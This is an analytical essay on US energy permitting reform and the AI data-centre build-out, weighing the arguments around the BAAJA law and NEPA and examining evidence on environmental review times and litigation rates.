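The case for computing power at home starts with electricity. The White House describes AI as the first digital service that requires the country to generate vastly more power than it does today. Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, named infrastructure as one of the areas in which the United States must lead to win. Location matters partly for security, and the AI Action Plan calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence agencies. But the administration also wants to export American AI systems and hardware to allies, so it cannot think that every useful data centre must be in the United States. The argument requires enough domestic capacity to stay ahead, but it doesn't specify how much that is.

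The White House says environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build at the speed required, according to TechTarget. Central to its argument is a comparison with China, which it says has rapidly expanded its grid while American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. When Trump signed BAAJA, he said that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one, Inquisitr reports. He blamed "red tape, regulation and endless litigation". Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that more than a trillion dollars of approved and funded projects were "just sitting there" because of permitting.

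Supporters of the race argument usually treat permits as one obstacle among several. The White House pairs permitting reform with a stronger grid and a trained workforce to build it. In a May 2025 hearing memo, the Republican-led House Natural Resources Committee (2025) listed cumbersome permitting alongside unreliable energy infrastructure and pressure from environmental groups to ignore traditional fuels. The committee warned that China was working to surpass the United States.

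The fourth premise gets the least attention. Its fullest defence is probably *Building Energy Dominance*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. The institute treats delay as a hidden tax, which developers pay in interest and in idle workers and equipment. It notes that total emissions of the six main air pollutants fell 79% over the past half-century while the economy grew. The institute argues that the country could drop many procedural steps and keep its limits on pollution, because repeated paperwork and duplicate requests protect nobody. It proposes quicker approval for routine work, binding deadlines for agencies, narrower court orders and a bigger role for states. BAAJA contains versions of several of these proposals.

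If that is right, the country gives up very little, and the gain from speed need not be huge to justify the change. But some of the proposals go beyond procedure. The institute wants Congress to disregard pollution that drifts in from abroad when deciding whether an area meets national air standards. More areas would then count as meeting them, and new plants there would face looser permit conditions. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, was also talking about substantive rules when he told a House hearing in June 2025 that overly restrictive air regulations could jeopardise America's ability to compete in the AI race (Reilly, 2025, *GOP says Clean Air Act must change to keep pace with AI*).

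An EPA proposal falls between the two. It would let companies start building the non-polluting parts of a gas plant, data centre or factory, such as wiring and cement pads, before they have an air permit. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, linked the change to "the next great technological forefront", according to Truthout's *Trump's EPA Wants to Fast Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*. The EPA would keep the emission limits and change only the order of permitting and construction.

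The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects technology companies' endorsements of the plan, starting with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called Trump America's unique advantage. Nvidia would sell more chips if data centres went up faster, whoever was ahead in the race. That gives critics a reason to be wary of Huang's endorsement, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true.

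The administration also defends faster permits on grounds unrelated to AI. Trump presented BAAJA as a way to compete with China, according to the summary in One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). But the headline of the White House's release, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026), is about energy bills, and high bills would be a reason to build even if China had no AI industry.

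### Permitting needs reform with or without a race

Zachary Liscow, a Yale law professor, considers the problem much older than AI. In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025), he writes that American cities pay on average about three times as much to build urban transit as cities in other rich and middle-income countries, and that the cost of a mile of interstate highway tripled in the later twentieth century. He thinks the permitting system is a likely cause, though he admits that causation is hard to establish. He also argues that delay now harms the climate, because solar, batteries and wind make up 95% of the capacity waiting to join the grid.

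Liscow doubts that the present system is fair, either. Using NEPA well is complicated and expensive, so rich communities do it best. A 2023 paper he co-wrote found that after NEPA passed, the more expensive highways went disproportionately to rich areas. A small, well-funded group can sue to hold up a project that most people want, including low-income people who need a bus or train to get to work. On this view, cutting back litigation can make decisions more democratic.

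He proposes a "green bargain" in which Congress would reduce lawsuits at the end of the process and strengthen planning and public participation at the start. Courts would no longer cancel a permit over an omission that was unlikely to have changed the outcome. German courts apply a similar test, which requires that an error be obvious and have influenced the result. Agencies could study fewer alternatives to clean energy and transit projects. In exchange, agencies would get more capacity to plan, developers and communities could settle disputes by negotiation, and the public would have better and more consistent ways to take part.

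Liscow acknowledges that if judges were less strict, agencies might skimp on their studies and miss cheaper or less harmful alternatives. He wants to keep NEPA because it requires the government to explain its reasons on the record. He also notes that planners were less likely to follow damaging old plans for inner-city highways after the law passed, though he does not say that NEPA was the cause.

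BAAJA's supporters outside the administration make a similar case. The Institute for Progress says BAAJA aims to lower energy bills, improve energy security and build more infrastructure, and expects it to benefit transport and housing as well. C2ES Action has worked since 2023 for reforms that remove barriers to clean energy investment and preserve core environmental protections. Economic modelling it commissioned projected that BAAJA would lower household electricity prices and cut the power sector's carbon emissions. Jason Grumet, who leads the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, predicts that major projects that used to need six to eight years to get permits could now get them in two or three.

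Senators Heinrich and Whitehouse accepted easier approvals for gas pipelines in a deal that also makes it easier to build power lines for wind and solar. Big construction companies liked the deal for different reasons. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, quotes Brendan Bechtel, who runs the engineering firm Bechtel, on "our broken federal permitting system".

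Reformers disagree about whether BAAJA was a good bargain. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, and two colleagues said there was "a clear and urgent need" for permitting reform, but opposed the bill because they thought it gutted NEPA. Other Democrats who voted against it wanted to wait for the new Congress, in which their party will control both chambers, and negotiate better terms. Liscow's plan also differs from BAAJA, because his test would still let a judge cancel a permit if the agency's error had probably changed the decision, while under BAAJA the permit survives a NEPA error either way. BAAJA does write public comment into law, but Earthjustice argues that the bill minimises early engagement and planning, which Liscow wanted to improve.

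These reformers can accept that there is a race, and some may welcome it as an extra reason to act. But their priorities should depend on the reason for reform. If the reason is the race, data centres and their power plants should come first, and there is little time to build new checks before removing old ones. If the reason is that America builds everything too slowly, a railway or a wind farm has as strong a claim as a data centre, and Congress has time to hire and train planners before it restricts lawsuits.

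The reformers' case also depends on someone other than judges holding agencies to account. Liscow points out that most democratic countries rely mainly on political oversight and supervision within government, along with scrutiny by legislators, the press and voters. Many of BAAJA's critics do not trust those checks while Trump is president.

### The race is a pretext for removing protections

Earthjustice comes closest to making this charge outright. On its campaign page *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability*, the group accuses the EPA of using the AI boom as "justification to gut pollution controls". It objects to a proposed rule that, it argues, would let data centres' backup generators escape clean air rules and leave neighbours uninformed. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how the group learned of a House bill that it thought would prevent civil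 lawsuits over data centre pollution. More than 100 organisations joined it in opposing the bill within 24 hours, and the House shelved it the next day.

A pretext is a reason that people give but do not act on. To show that the race is a pretext, critics must show either that the administration would do the same without it, or that the administration passes up chances to win the race when they do not suit its other aims. They rely mostly on the second kind of evidence, above all the treatment of wind and solar power.

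Climate Power argues that wind, solar and batteries are the cheapest and fastest way to power data centres, and that the administration is gutting them while calling AI an existential threat. Representative Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, accuses the administration of illegally blocking wind and solar projects, firing permitting staff and cutting agencies' budgets. Without all that, "we'd be having a very different conversation about permitting legislation", he said in *President Trump and Congressional Republicans are waging an all out war*, remarks published by the committee's Democrats. On this argument, firing permitting staff is inconsistent with wanting approvals as soon as possible.

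Executive Order 14318 favours "dispatchable baseload" sources, which can supply steady power when the grid operator calls on them. Wind and solar cannot do that alone. Wright says BAAJA will make renewables easier to build, and Jarrod Agen, who directs Trump's National Energy Dominance Council, says the administration will follow the language of the law. The dispute is therefore partly about engineering and partly about whether officials will do what they say.

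Critics also point out that much of the new law has nothing to do with AI. Abigail Dillen, the president of Earthjustice Action, complained that BAAJA speeds up "all kinds of projects that should never be built", from data centres to immigration detention centres. The law's breadth is awkward for anyone who defends all of it as a response to China, but less so for Heinrich, Whitehouse and the clean power industry, who wanted a law that covered many kinds of project.

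Huffman also denies that NEPA is to blame for America's permitting problems, calling the idea "the most tired lie in Washington" in the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Huffman Blasts "SPEED Act" as Polluter Giveaway* (2025). The America the Beautiful for All Coalition (2026), writing for 62 organisations, attributes delay to understaffed agencies, incomplete applications, poor planning and a failure to consult communities early. If the coalition is right, Congress has weakened the law without fixing the problem. In the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Huffman Statement on Trump's Latest Attack on NEPA, Public Input*, Huffman warned that one change, having each agency write its own NEPA procedures, is legally risky and will slow projects down.

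Many opponents object to the loss of protections and make no claim about motives. Loren Blackford, the Sierra Club's executive director, supports BAAJA's renewable energy provisions but said the law "strips power away from communities and Tribes" and hands more of it to a president "waging a war on clean energy". In October 2025, the Center for Biological Diversity and hundreds of other groups signed a letter against proposals that would stop federal or state authorities from regulating the AI industry. One of their examples was an instruction to FERC to approve data centre grid connections within 60 days.

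The attorneys general were mainly concerned with the powers of their states. In October nine of them, including Campbell and Brown (2026) of Massachusetts and Washington, told Senate leaders that they shared the bill's goals of cheaper energy, more jobs and clean power. But they feared that parts of it would "unnecessarily intrude upon states' rights" and limit the ability of states and Indigenous peoples to protect public health. In November 17 attorneys general requested changes to the bill, judging by the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AG Brown calls for additional revisions on permitting reform bill*, though some press reports describe their letter as opposing it. A state can want the country to lead in AI and still want control over how pipelines affect its rivers.

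One version of Earthjustice's argument would hold even if the administration were entirely sincere. Earthjustice writes that the race to build data centres must not deprive people of clean air, clean water or access to the courts. On that view, it doesn't matter how much faster the country could build without these rights. Supporters of the race argument would reply that governments make such trade-offs all the time, and that any law that allows some pollution has already made one.

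### The build-out should slow down

In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres until strong national safeguards were in place for workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment. The bill would bar new or upgraded data centres from raising people's utility bills, harming the environment or making climate change worse, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

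Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to write the rules before companies build data centers. The best argument for that order is bargaining power. A company that needs permission to build has a reason to accept conditions. Once the data center is built, the local government depends on its tax revenue, the utility has spent money on new lines, and few people want to shut it down. BAAJA's protection for existing permits strengthens this worry. *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents feared it would accelerate the boom and lock in the administration's decisions on federal land.

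The safeguards in the bill also go beyond what a permit covers. An agency can make a developer install cleaner turbines or move a building off a wetland, but it cannot use a wetland permit to protect an office worker whose job an AI system might take over. A better environmental review will not satisfy someone who objects to what data centres are for.

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called a moratorium "China First". Supporters could reply that leadership in AI is worth less than the White House believes, or that the United States can give up part of its lead, since the White House itself describes the country as the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and AI models. They could also seek an agreement under which China slows down too. Such an agreement would need Beijing's consent and a way to verify compliance by both sides, whereas Congress could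 pass a moratorium without either if it thought the lead unimportant.

Local moratoria rest on narrower grounds. A resident who wants her county to stop approving data centres may have no view on AI and be worried about her electricity bill, her well or the noise. In Maine the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a proposed pause. According to BAAJA's opponents, voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict very large data centres in November 2026. Many of these voters presumably want the buildings elsewhere, and a project refused by one county may simply move to the next. AI itself was also unpopular in an NBC poll from early March 2026, in which 57% of registered voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits and 26% felt positive about it.

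People who want a pause would welcome a lawsuit that holds up a gas plant for two years, while the White House would see it as a setback. But if permits do little to slow data centres, strict permitting is a poor way to get a pause, and its supporters would need an outright ban like the one Sanders proposes.

### Questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it.

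1. How long does environmental review take, and how much of that time does the review itself cause? Reformers need to show that projects wait for the study to finish. Huffman and the 62 groups need to show that the time goes on understaffed agencies, poor applications or developers who are not ready to build.

2. How often do lawsuits stop or delay projects? A few famous cases prove little. Those who want fewer lawsuits need to know how many projects end up in court, how long the cases last and whether the threat of a suit makes agencies write longer studies. Those who want to keep them need to show that plaintiffs often win because an agency made a serious mistake.

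3. What sets the finish date of an AI data centre? Project managers call the chain of steps that fixes it the critical path, and shortening any other step saves no time. Blum calls power the biggest obstacle, but power can be late because of a permit, a missing turbine or a queue for a grid connection. The race argument fails if permits are seldom on the critical path.

4. Have earlier reforms made construction faster? Grumet's forecast of two to three years is only a forecast until projects finish under the new law. A good test would compare similar projects before and after a reform, or in places with and without one, and would measure when the project opened as well as when it got its permit.

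5. What does the public lose? Defenders of review need cases in which a study, a comment or a lawsuit changed a project for the better, or in which skipping a step led to harm. The America First Policy Institute needs evidence that pollution limits work as well when there are fewer procedures around them.

6. Does the lead over China depend on faster permits? Supporters need to show how much computing power the United States would lack without fast-tracking, and that a shortfall of that size could cost it the lead. Sceptics could show that chips or research matter more, or that the lead is wide enough to survive some delay. They could also show that developers find ways round slow permits.

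7. Will the administration approve whatever power is quickest to build? Its decisions on wind and solar under BAAJA will be the best evidence on whether the race is a pretext. Quick approvals would weaken the charge. If wind farms keep waiting while gas plants move ahead, the administration will need an engineering reason for each decision.

Even good answers to all seven questions would leave a disagreement about values. A family living beside a gas plant breathes its exhaust, while the gain from an AI lead, if there is one, goes to the whole country. Two people could agree on the size of the harm and the gain and still disagree about whether the family should have a right to stop the plant.

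## How long environmental review takes

People in the permitting debate cite very different figures for how long an environmental impact statement (EIS) takes. The American Council of Engineering Companies' policy brief *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives an average of more than 4.5 years. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024.

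The White House Council on Environmental Quality produced both the 4.5-year average and the 2025 count. The average first appeared in the council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (2018). Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) repeated the average with more data, covering 1,276 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The 2025 count extends to 2024 and covers 1,903 statements. ACEC writes that the average "now" exceeds 4.5 years, but that figure describes reviews that ended in 2018 or earlier.

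### Why the figures differ

About a year of the gap between estimates comes from using the mean rather than the median. If five reviews take one, two, two, three and twelve years, the median is two years, but the twelve-year review raises the mean to four. A few very slow federal reviews raise the mean in the same way. From 2010 to 2018, the mean was 4.5 years and the median was 3.5.

The end point accounts for roughly another four months. The older counts ran from the notice of intent, which opens the process, to the record of decision. The 2025 count stops at the final statement, which lowers the 2010–2018 median from 3.5 years to 3.2. The council changed the end point partly because the two-year deadline Congress set in 2023 runs to the final statement, and partly because an agency may delay its decision for reasons unrelated to the study. Both reasons are fair, but a developer cannot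 build until the agency decides, so the older end point is more relevant to developers.

The remaining one-year drop is a real improvement. Measured with the same kind of average and to the same end point, review time fell from 3.2 years for 2010–2018 to 2.2 years for 2024, though the drop alone doesn't show what caused it.

| Statements finished in | Clock stops at | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
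|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2018 | Final statement | Not given | 3.2 |
| 2021–2024 | Record of decision | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 2021–2024 | Final statement | Not given | 2.4 |
| 2024 | Final statement | Not given | 2.2 |

*2024 Annual NEPA Report* (Nicholson, ed., 2025) contains an independent analysis of 122 final statements for the National Association of Environmental Professionals, whose members work on these studies. For 2024, the mean time to the final statement was 4.4 years and the median 2.8, so the choice of average still matters. These times are longer than the council's, probably in part because the association included supplemental statements, which agencies write to update earlier studies. One passage gives 52.5% as the share that met the two-year deadline, but the accompanying table gives 33%, and the higher figure matches the share finished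 within three years. The council's own figure for the two-year deadline in 2024 was 41%.

An advocate can truthfully quote either 2.2 or 4.4 years for the same year. The median is the better guide to a typical review, but a lender deciding whether to back a project also needs to know how long the slowest reviews take. The Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the federal land in the West, finished 31 environmental impact statements in 2024, with a median of 2.1 years. The quickest took about 14 months and the slowest more than 16 years.

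Slow reviews are fairly common. Of the 1,276 statements in the council's 2020 count, a quarter took more than six years and 84 took more than ten. The council did not investigate why.

National figures also mix very different kinds of project. Between 2010 and 2018, reviews took an average of 7.4 years at the Federal Highway Administration, six at the Army Corps of Engineers and 2.7 at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A year with a larger share of highway projects will look slower even if no agency's reviews take longer. On average, 2 years and 8 months of the 4.5 years passed before the agency published a draft for comment. The final statement took another 17 months, and the decision came five months after that.

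### No official figures for 2025 or 2026

In August 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality's list *CEQ Publications and Reports* still showed the January 2025 count as the latest. The government has rewritten its procedures since then, so the count does not cover reviews done under the new ones.

The administration claims large gains. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since January 2025, and emergency procedures that let the Interior Department approve energy and mining projects in less than 28 days. In one example, the Forest Service used an exclusion to review logging and replanting after a fire in 16 days. The White House gives no completion time for impact statements. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Ted Boling, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, says the government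 has not released enough solid data to show whether permitting as a whole is faster.

Other sources don't fill the gap in timing data. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), an online tracker, adds environmental impact statements filed in 2025 and 2026 but can lack the start dates needed to time them. The Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report, Fiscal Q2 January* (2026) counts 27 reviews and authorisations that agencies completed for large projects between January and March 2026, but this count doesn't measure how long they took.

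In a June 2025 letter to Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) listed the reviews that had missed the new statutory deadlines since June 2023. Agencies reported 153 late environmental assessments, 85 of them from the Army Corps, and two late impact statements. The deadline for impact statements is two years, so almost none begun under the new law could have been late yet. Reporting was voluntary, and agencies with nothing late did not have to reply, so the council could not distinguish agencies that met every deadline from those that ignored the request.

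Some delays had little to do with the environmental study. The Coast Guard, for example, had nearly finished its assessment of repairs to a station at Tillamook when the design changed, according to an attachment from the Council on Environmental Quality.

### Most energy projects need no impact statement

Agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year that fall under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they finished 123 impact statements in 2024. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the Clean Air Task Force, a climate group, analysed about 32,000 energy reviews using documents that a national laboratory had gathered. Of those reviews, 91% were categorical exclusions.

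Like the government-wide share, that figure includes many minor actions, such as research grants and administrative tasks. Zapatka and Landau's data on the two lighter kinds of review are substantially complete only for the Energy Department and the Bureau of Land Management. They are thin for the Army Corps, the Forest Service and FERC, which would handle the wetland, the forest crossing and the pipeline in the hypothetical data centre project.

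For energy projects that do need an impact statement, the time varies a great deal by type. The table below combines the council's 2020 figures with those of Zapatka and Landau and two other sources. *How Long Does It Take?* is from Resources for the Future, an independent research institute in Washington. *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, covers only large projects on the federal permitting dashboard.

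| Type of project | Months for an impact statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy storage | 16 (median) | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| Solar | 21 (median) | Zapatka and Landau |
| Solar | 27 (mean) | Resources for the Future |
| Pipelines and other FERC projects | 27 (median) | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Nuclear licensing | 31 (median) | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Low-carbon energy and power lines together | 33 (median) | Zapatka and Landau |
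| Power lines | 44 (median) | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| Onshore wind | 45 (mean) | Resources for the Future |

The rows cover different years and samples, so small gaps between them mean little. Even the lighter form of review, an environmental assessment, is slow for power lines. It took a median of 29 months in the George Washington figures, compared with 17 for renewable energy and 10 for storage. The developer of the hypothetical project could therefore wait longer for permission to cross a few miles of forest than for the whole pipeline.

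### Before and after the review

Environmental review takes up only part of a project's timeline. Resources for the Future traced nearly all the large solar, onshore wind and geothermal projects on federal and tribal land that completed a NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. It found 92 projects, 51 with an impact statement and 41 with an environmental assessment. No single database lists them, so it pieced together their dates from agency records, trade publications and local news.

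About 62% of the solar and wind projects with impact statements went from notice of intent to decision within two years. The averages in the table, 27 months for solar and 45 for wind, are below the council's 54-month average for all projects. A Resources for the Future press release, *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster*, gives slightly lower averages of 26 months for solar and 43 for wind.

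The whole process took much longer. None of the 16 solar projects with complete records reached full operation within five years of the developer's first application, and nine took at least seven years. Some of that time passed before the formal review. Twelve solar projects took more than two years to get from the application to the notice of intent, while eight took less. All 13 wind projects with known dates completed that stage in under two years.

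Even after approval, at least nine of the 24 surviving solar projects took four years or longer to start operating, as did about half of the 14 surviving wind projects. The counts differ slightly between parts of the Resources for the Future study, but not enough to change this finding. Money problems caused some of the delay, and the researchers suspect that waiting for a grid connection also did.

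The Bureau of Land Management also requires developers with approved projects to submit plans for matters such as fire, erosion and site restoration, and then wait for a "notice to proceed" before building. Seven of 16 solar projects received the notice within a month, but one, Desert Harvest, took 78 months. The figures do not separate the agency's delays from the developer's, and a developer short of money has no reason to hurry with its plans.

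Nine of the 51 projects with impact statements were terminated, seven solar and two wind. Lawsuits caused or contributed to three of the terminations, according to the institute's magazine, Resources. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the researchers left out projects that did not complete their review, including any that developers abandoned partway through, perhaps because of the review itself.

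### Whether other permits cause the delay

A large project may need eight or more federal permits, and the George Washington researchers used the dashboard to time each one separately. Their main sample consists of FAST-41 projects, along with transport and other projects on the dashboard.

The median impact statement took 41 months. Several permits that developers often complain about took much less time. Consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service about protected species took 3.5 months, and an Army Corps wetland permit took 10.4. A right of way from the Bureau of Indian Affairs took 44 months and a licence to export natural gas took 73, both longer than the impact statement. The researchers conclude that differences in timing depend less on NEPA than on which other permits a project needs and in what order. They think agencies could save more time by fixing particular permits, and by coordinating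 better once the NEPA review is over, than by changing NEPA.

Among projects formally enrolled in FAST-41, the median wetland permit took 28 months, nearly as long as the median environmental impact statement, at 30. Some of the permit time is spent waiting for the NEPA review. The Army Corps of Engineers must identify the least damaging practicable option, which it can't do until the NEPA study has settled the alternatives. Wildlife consultations also have to wait for a firm design. When a permit depends on the review in this way, shortening the review could speed up both.

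The researchers also argue that NEPA helps permits move in parallel, because agencies use one study to coordinate their work. For each type of project, they divided the number of permits needed by the number under way at any one time, so a result close to one means that most permits overlap. When they removed the NEPA reviews and recalculated, the result fell for 11 types of infrastructure. By their own definition, this means the remaining permits overlapped more, which is the opposite of what they infer. NEPA may still help agencies coordinate, but these numbers do not show it.

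They also ask whether a few outliers cause most of the delay. Medians cannot show this because extreme values have little effect on them. The council found that a quarter of statements took more than six years, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a handful of projects.

Some of the medians look unreliable. The median is 3.2 months for a combined licence to build and operate a nuclear plant, and 107 months for a notice of proposed construction. The researchers don't say how many projects each figure covers, and a median based on one or two projects, or on wrongly entered dates, could easily be that far off. They also warn that developers chose to join FAST-41, so the times don't represent projects outside it.

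### What the figures leave out

All the federal counts start with the notice of intent, but some agencies gather data, consult other agencies and make the applicant supply studies before they issue it. An agency that does more of this beforehand will appear to finish its reviews faster, even if the developer waits just as long. In the Resources for the Future data, solar projects took nearly 23 months on average with an environmental assessment and 27 months with a full impact statement. The average for assessments is so high because agencies did not have to publish a notice for them, so the researchers started the clock at the application or another early contact.

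The Interior Department's 28-day procedure is hard to judge because some of the work may happen before the 28 days begin. For example, a team cannot survey a desert for tortoises in 28 days if the animals are active in only some months, so the surveys would have to come first. To measure whether the procedure saves time, researchers would need to know when the developer began its work.

The council's figures also make reviews look longer than they are because they include pauses. Work on an EIS can stop when the applicant runs out of money or changes its plans. The council could not subtract these pauses because agencies do not consistently record when work stops and restarts.

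Every figure above covers only finished reviews, which can mislead while the rules are changing. If an agency finishes its easy cases quickly and leaves the hard ones open, the median falls at first and rises when the hard cases end. The council suggests survival analysis, which would follow all the reviews that began in a given year, including those still open. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Agencies also published fewer draft and final statements in 2024 (221) than in 2015 (381), so the recent ones may cover a different mix of projects.

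Counts of environmental reviews leave out projects that were never proposed. The Institute for Progress argues in *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* that the law has left an "invisible graveyard" of infrastructure. Resources for the Future accepts that fear of a long review may have kept developers off federal land. Projects that went through formal review supplied only about 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity that the country added between 2010 and 2023. Those shares could mean that NEPA hardly matters to renewable energy, or that developers deliberately avoid it. Developers also have other reasons to prefer private land, such as being closer to customers and power lines. A survey of the sites developers considered and rejected would help distinguish these explanations, but none of these studies attempted one.

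The threat of a lawsuit can lengthen a review even if nobody sues. The George Washington researchers report that the median final impact statement is 447 pages long, while some early ones had fewer than ten. They call the risk of litigation a key reason for the growth, because agencies try to leave no omissions a judge could fault. The extra months count as review time, even though the threat of litigation caused them. Longer studies may also reflect better science and more laws to comply with, and no one has measured how much each contributes. Review times exclude time spent in court after the decision, as the law article *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) notes.

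### Is review rarely the main cause?

The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours strong regulation, says environmental reviews are "rarely the primary cause of delay" over the life of a project. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data to show otherwise, but a lack of data is weak support for either side.

Federal environmental review causes little delay for the great majority of federal actions, because a categorical exclusion usually takes days or weeks. Many solar farms and data centre buildings on private land have no federal nexus, so they don't need federal review at all. The effect is harder to judge for the large pipelines, power lines and power plants that need a full study, and it seems to depend on the type of project.

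Resources for the Future examined why 11 of the 32 solar reviews it studied ran long. In four cases, the developer changed its design or the project changed hands, sometimes through bankruptcy, as cheap solar panels displaced an older technology that concentrates the sun's heat. In another four, environmental or tribal concerns raised in the review led developers to redesign and shrink their projects. Only three ran long because of the agency's own process. People who want faster approvals would count the second group as delay, while defenders of NEPA would say the law had worked as intended.

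The evidence on wind is less favorable to the law's defenders. Eight of the 16 wind reviews took more than two years. An extended agency process was a cause in seven of those eight, and two of the seven also involved defeats in court. These numbers are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that review "rarely" causes delays. Power lines may be worse, since their impact statements took a median of 44 months, but nobody has sorted those delays by cause.

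Even a four-year review delays a project only if the review is on the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines when the project can finish. Researchers at Resources for the Future tried to test this by matching the projects they studied to national records of grid connection requests. They had to give up, partly because only six of the 51 grid operators in those records published the names of all their queued projects.

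## How much lawsuits delay projects

The review times above don't include delays from most lawsuits, which start after an agency finishes its study or announces its decision. Researchers disagree sharply about how common lawsuits are, with published estimates for solar farms ranging from under 1% to 64%.

### How often opponents sue

The 64% figure comes from Bennon and Wilson (2023), *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. They started with the Council on Environmental Quality's list of 1,161 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and mid-2018, and kept the 355 that covered large transport or energy projects. They then searched legal databases for each project by name. Many cases settle before a judge writes an opinion, so they searched for settlements and lawyers' briefs as well as rulings.

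Opponents had filed lawsuits challenging 100 of the 355 projects (28%) before construction. For 89 of those projects, at least one suit claimed a breach of NEPA. Suits over the other 11 projects relied on other federal laws or on state law.

| Type of project | Projects in sample | Share that opponents sued over | Average review (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Pipelines | 18 | 50% or 56% | 2.1 |
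| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Power lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |

The study gives two pipeline figures in different places, and they differ by one project out of 18. Other rates also rest on very few cases, such as the wind figure, which is five farms out of 13. The sample has no data centres and only two gas plants, so it is little use for judging the plants that AI developers build on site.

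Energy projects got through review faster than transport projects but ended up in court more often. Bennon and Wilson think private funding explains much of this. A solar developer with its own money invested will accept some risk of a lawsuit to get a quick decision. A highway department spending public money can keep adding to its study until opponents have little left to challenge, a practice called litigation-proofing.

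By the autumn of 2022, 47% of the 355 projects were operating, 24% were under construction and 16% were still in planning. Sponsors had cancelled the other 14%. Sponsors were more likely to cancel a project that opponents had sued over, even after the researchers controlled for project type. That doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the cancellations, because a badly sited or poorly financed project may attract opponents and also fail for reasons unrelated to a lawsuit.

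In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that opponents brought federal environmental suits over about 3% of wind projects and under 1% of solar projects between 2010 and 2021. They call it a myth that opponents routinely use environmental laws against new infrastructure. All four are law scholars, and two used to work on such cases at the Justice Department.

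The two studies find fairly similar numbers of solar projects that ended up in court, but their percentages differ widely because they divide by different totals. Adelman and colleagues count eight, which is under 1% of all large solar farms, so there must be more than 800 of those. Bennon and Wilson, who include suits under state law, report 64%, or 14 of the 22 projects that needed a full impact statement. Most of the other farms stand on private land and need no federal decision, so opponents have nothing to challenge in federal court.

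Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers the same sample of renewable projects as the institute's study of review times. Opponents sued over 12 of the 32 solar projects and 8 of the 16 wind projects that had an impact statement, and over 3 of the 41 renewable projects that had only the shorter environmental assessment.

The researchers John Ruple and Kayla Race give the lowest estimate, one suit for every 450 NEPA decisions. Bennon and Wilson object to this way of counting because nearly all those decisions are categorical exclusions for minor actions.

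The low figure is the better starting point for judging whether federal lawsuits hold back solar power across the country, although it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they feared a suit. The high figures are more relevant to the developer of the hypothetical data centre, because its pipeline and power line both need federal approval. If the risk of a suit is 50% for the pipeline and 31% for the line, the chance of a suit over at least one of them would be about 65% if the risks were independent. They probably aren't, since the same neighbours may oppose both. The short forest crossing also might not need a full impact statement.

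All 14 solar cases that Adelman and colleagues found were in California, and they involved sensitive desert habitat, tribal concerns or solar thermal plants, which do more damage. Wind suits were concentrated among offshore projects in the Atlantic. Public opposition to a wind or solar project led to a federal environmental suit only 12% of the time. Most opponents went to county boards or state courts, which are quicker and more responsive to local pressure.

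### Who sues and who wins

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit these suits, has assembled two sets of cases. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022. *The Procedural Hangover*, a later study, covers more than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts.

Agencies won about 80% of the appeals, and 71% of those over energy projects. In 26% of the rulings in the larger set, the court found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise or redo its analysis. Environmental groups and other non-profits brought 72% of the appeals and took part in 75% of the judgments in the larger set. Ten of these groups brought 35% of the non-profits' appeals, and one group appeared in 28% of the energy rulings in the larger set.

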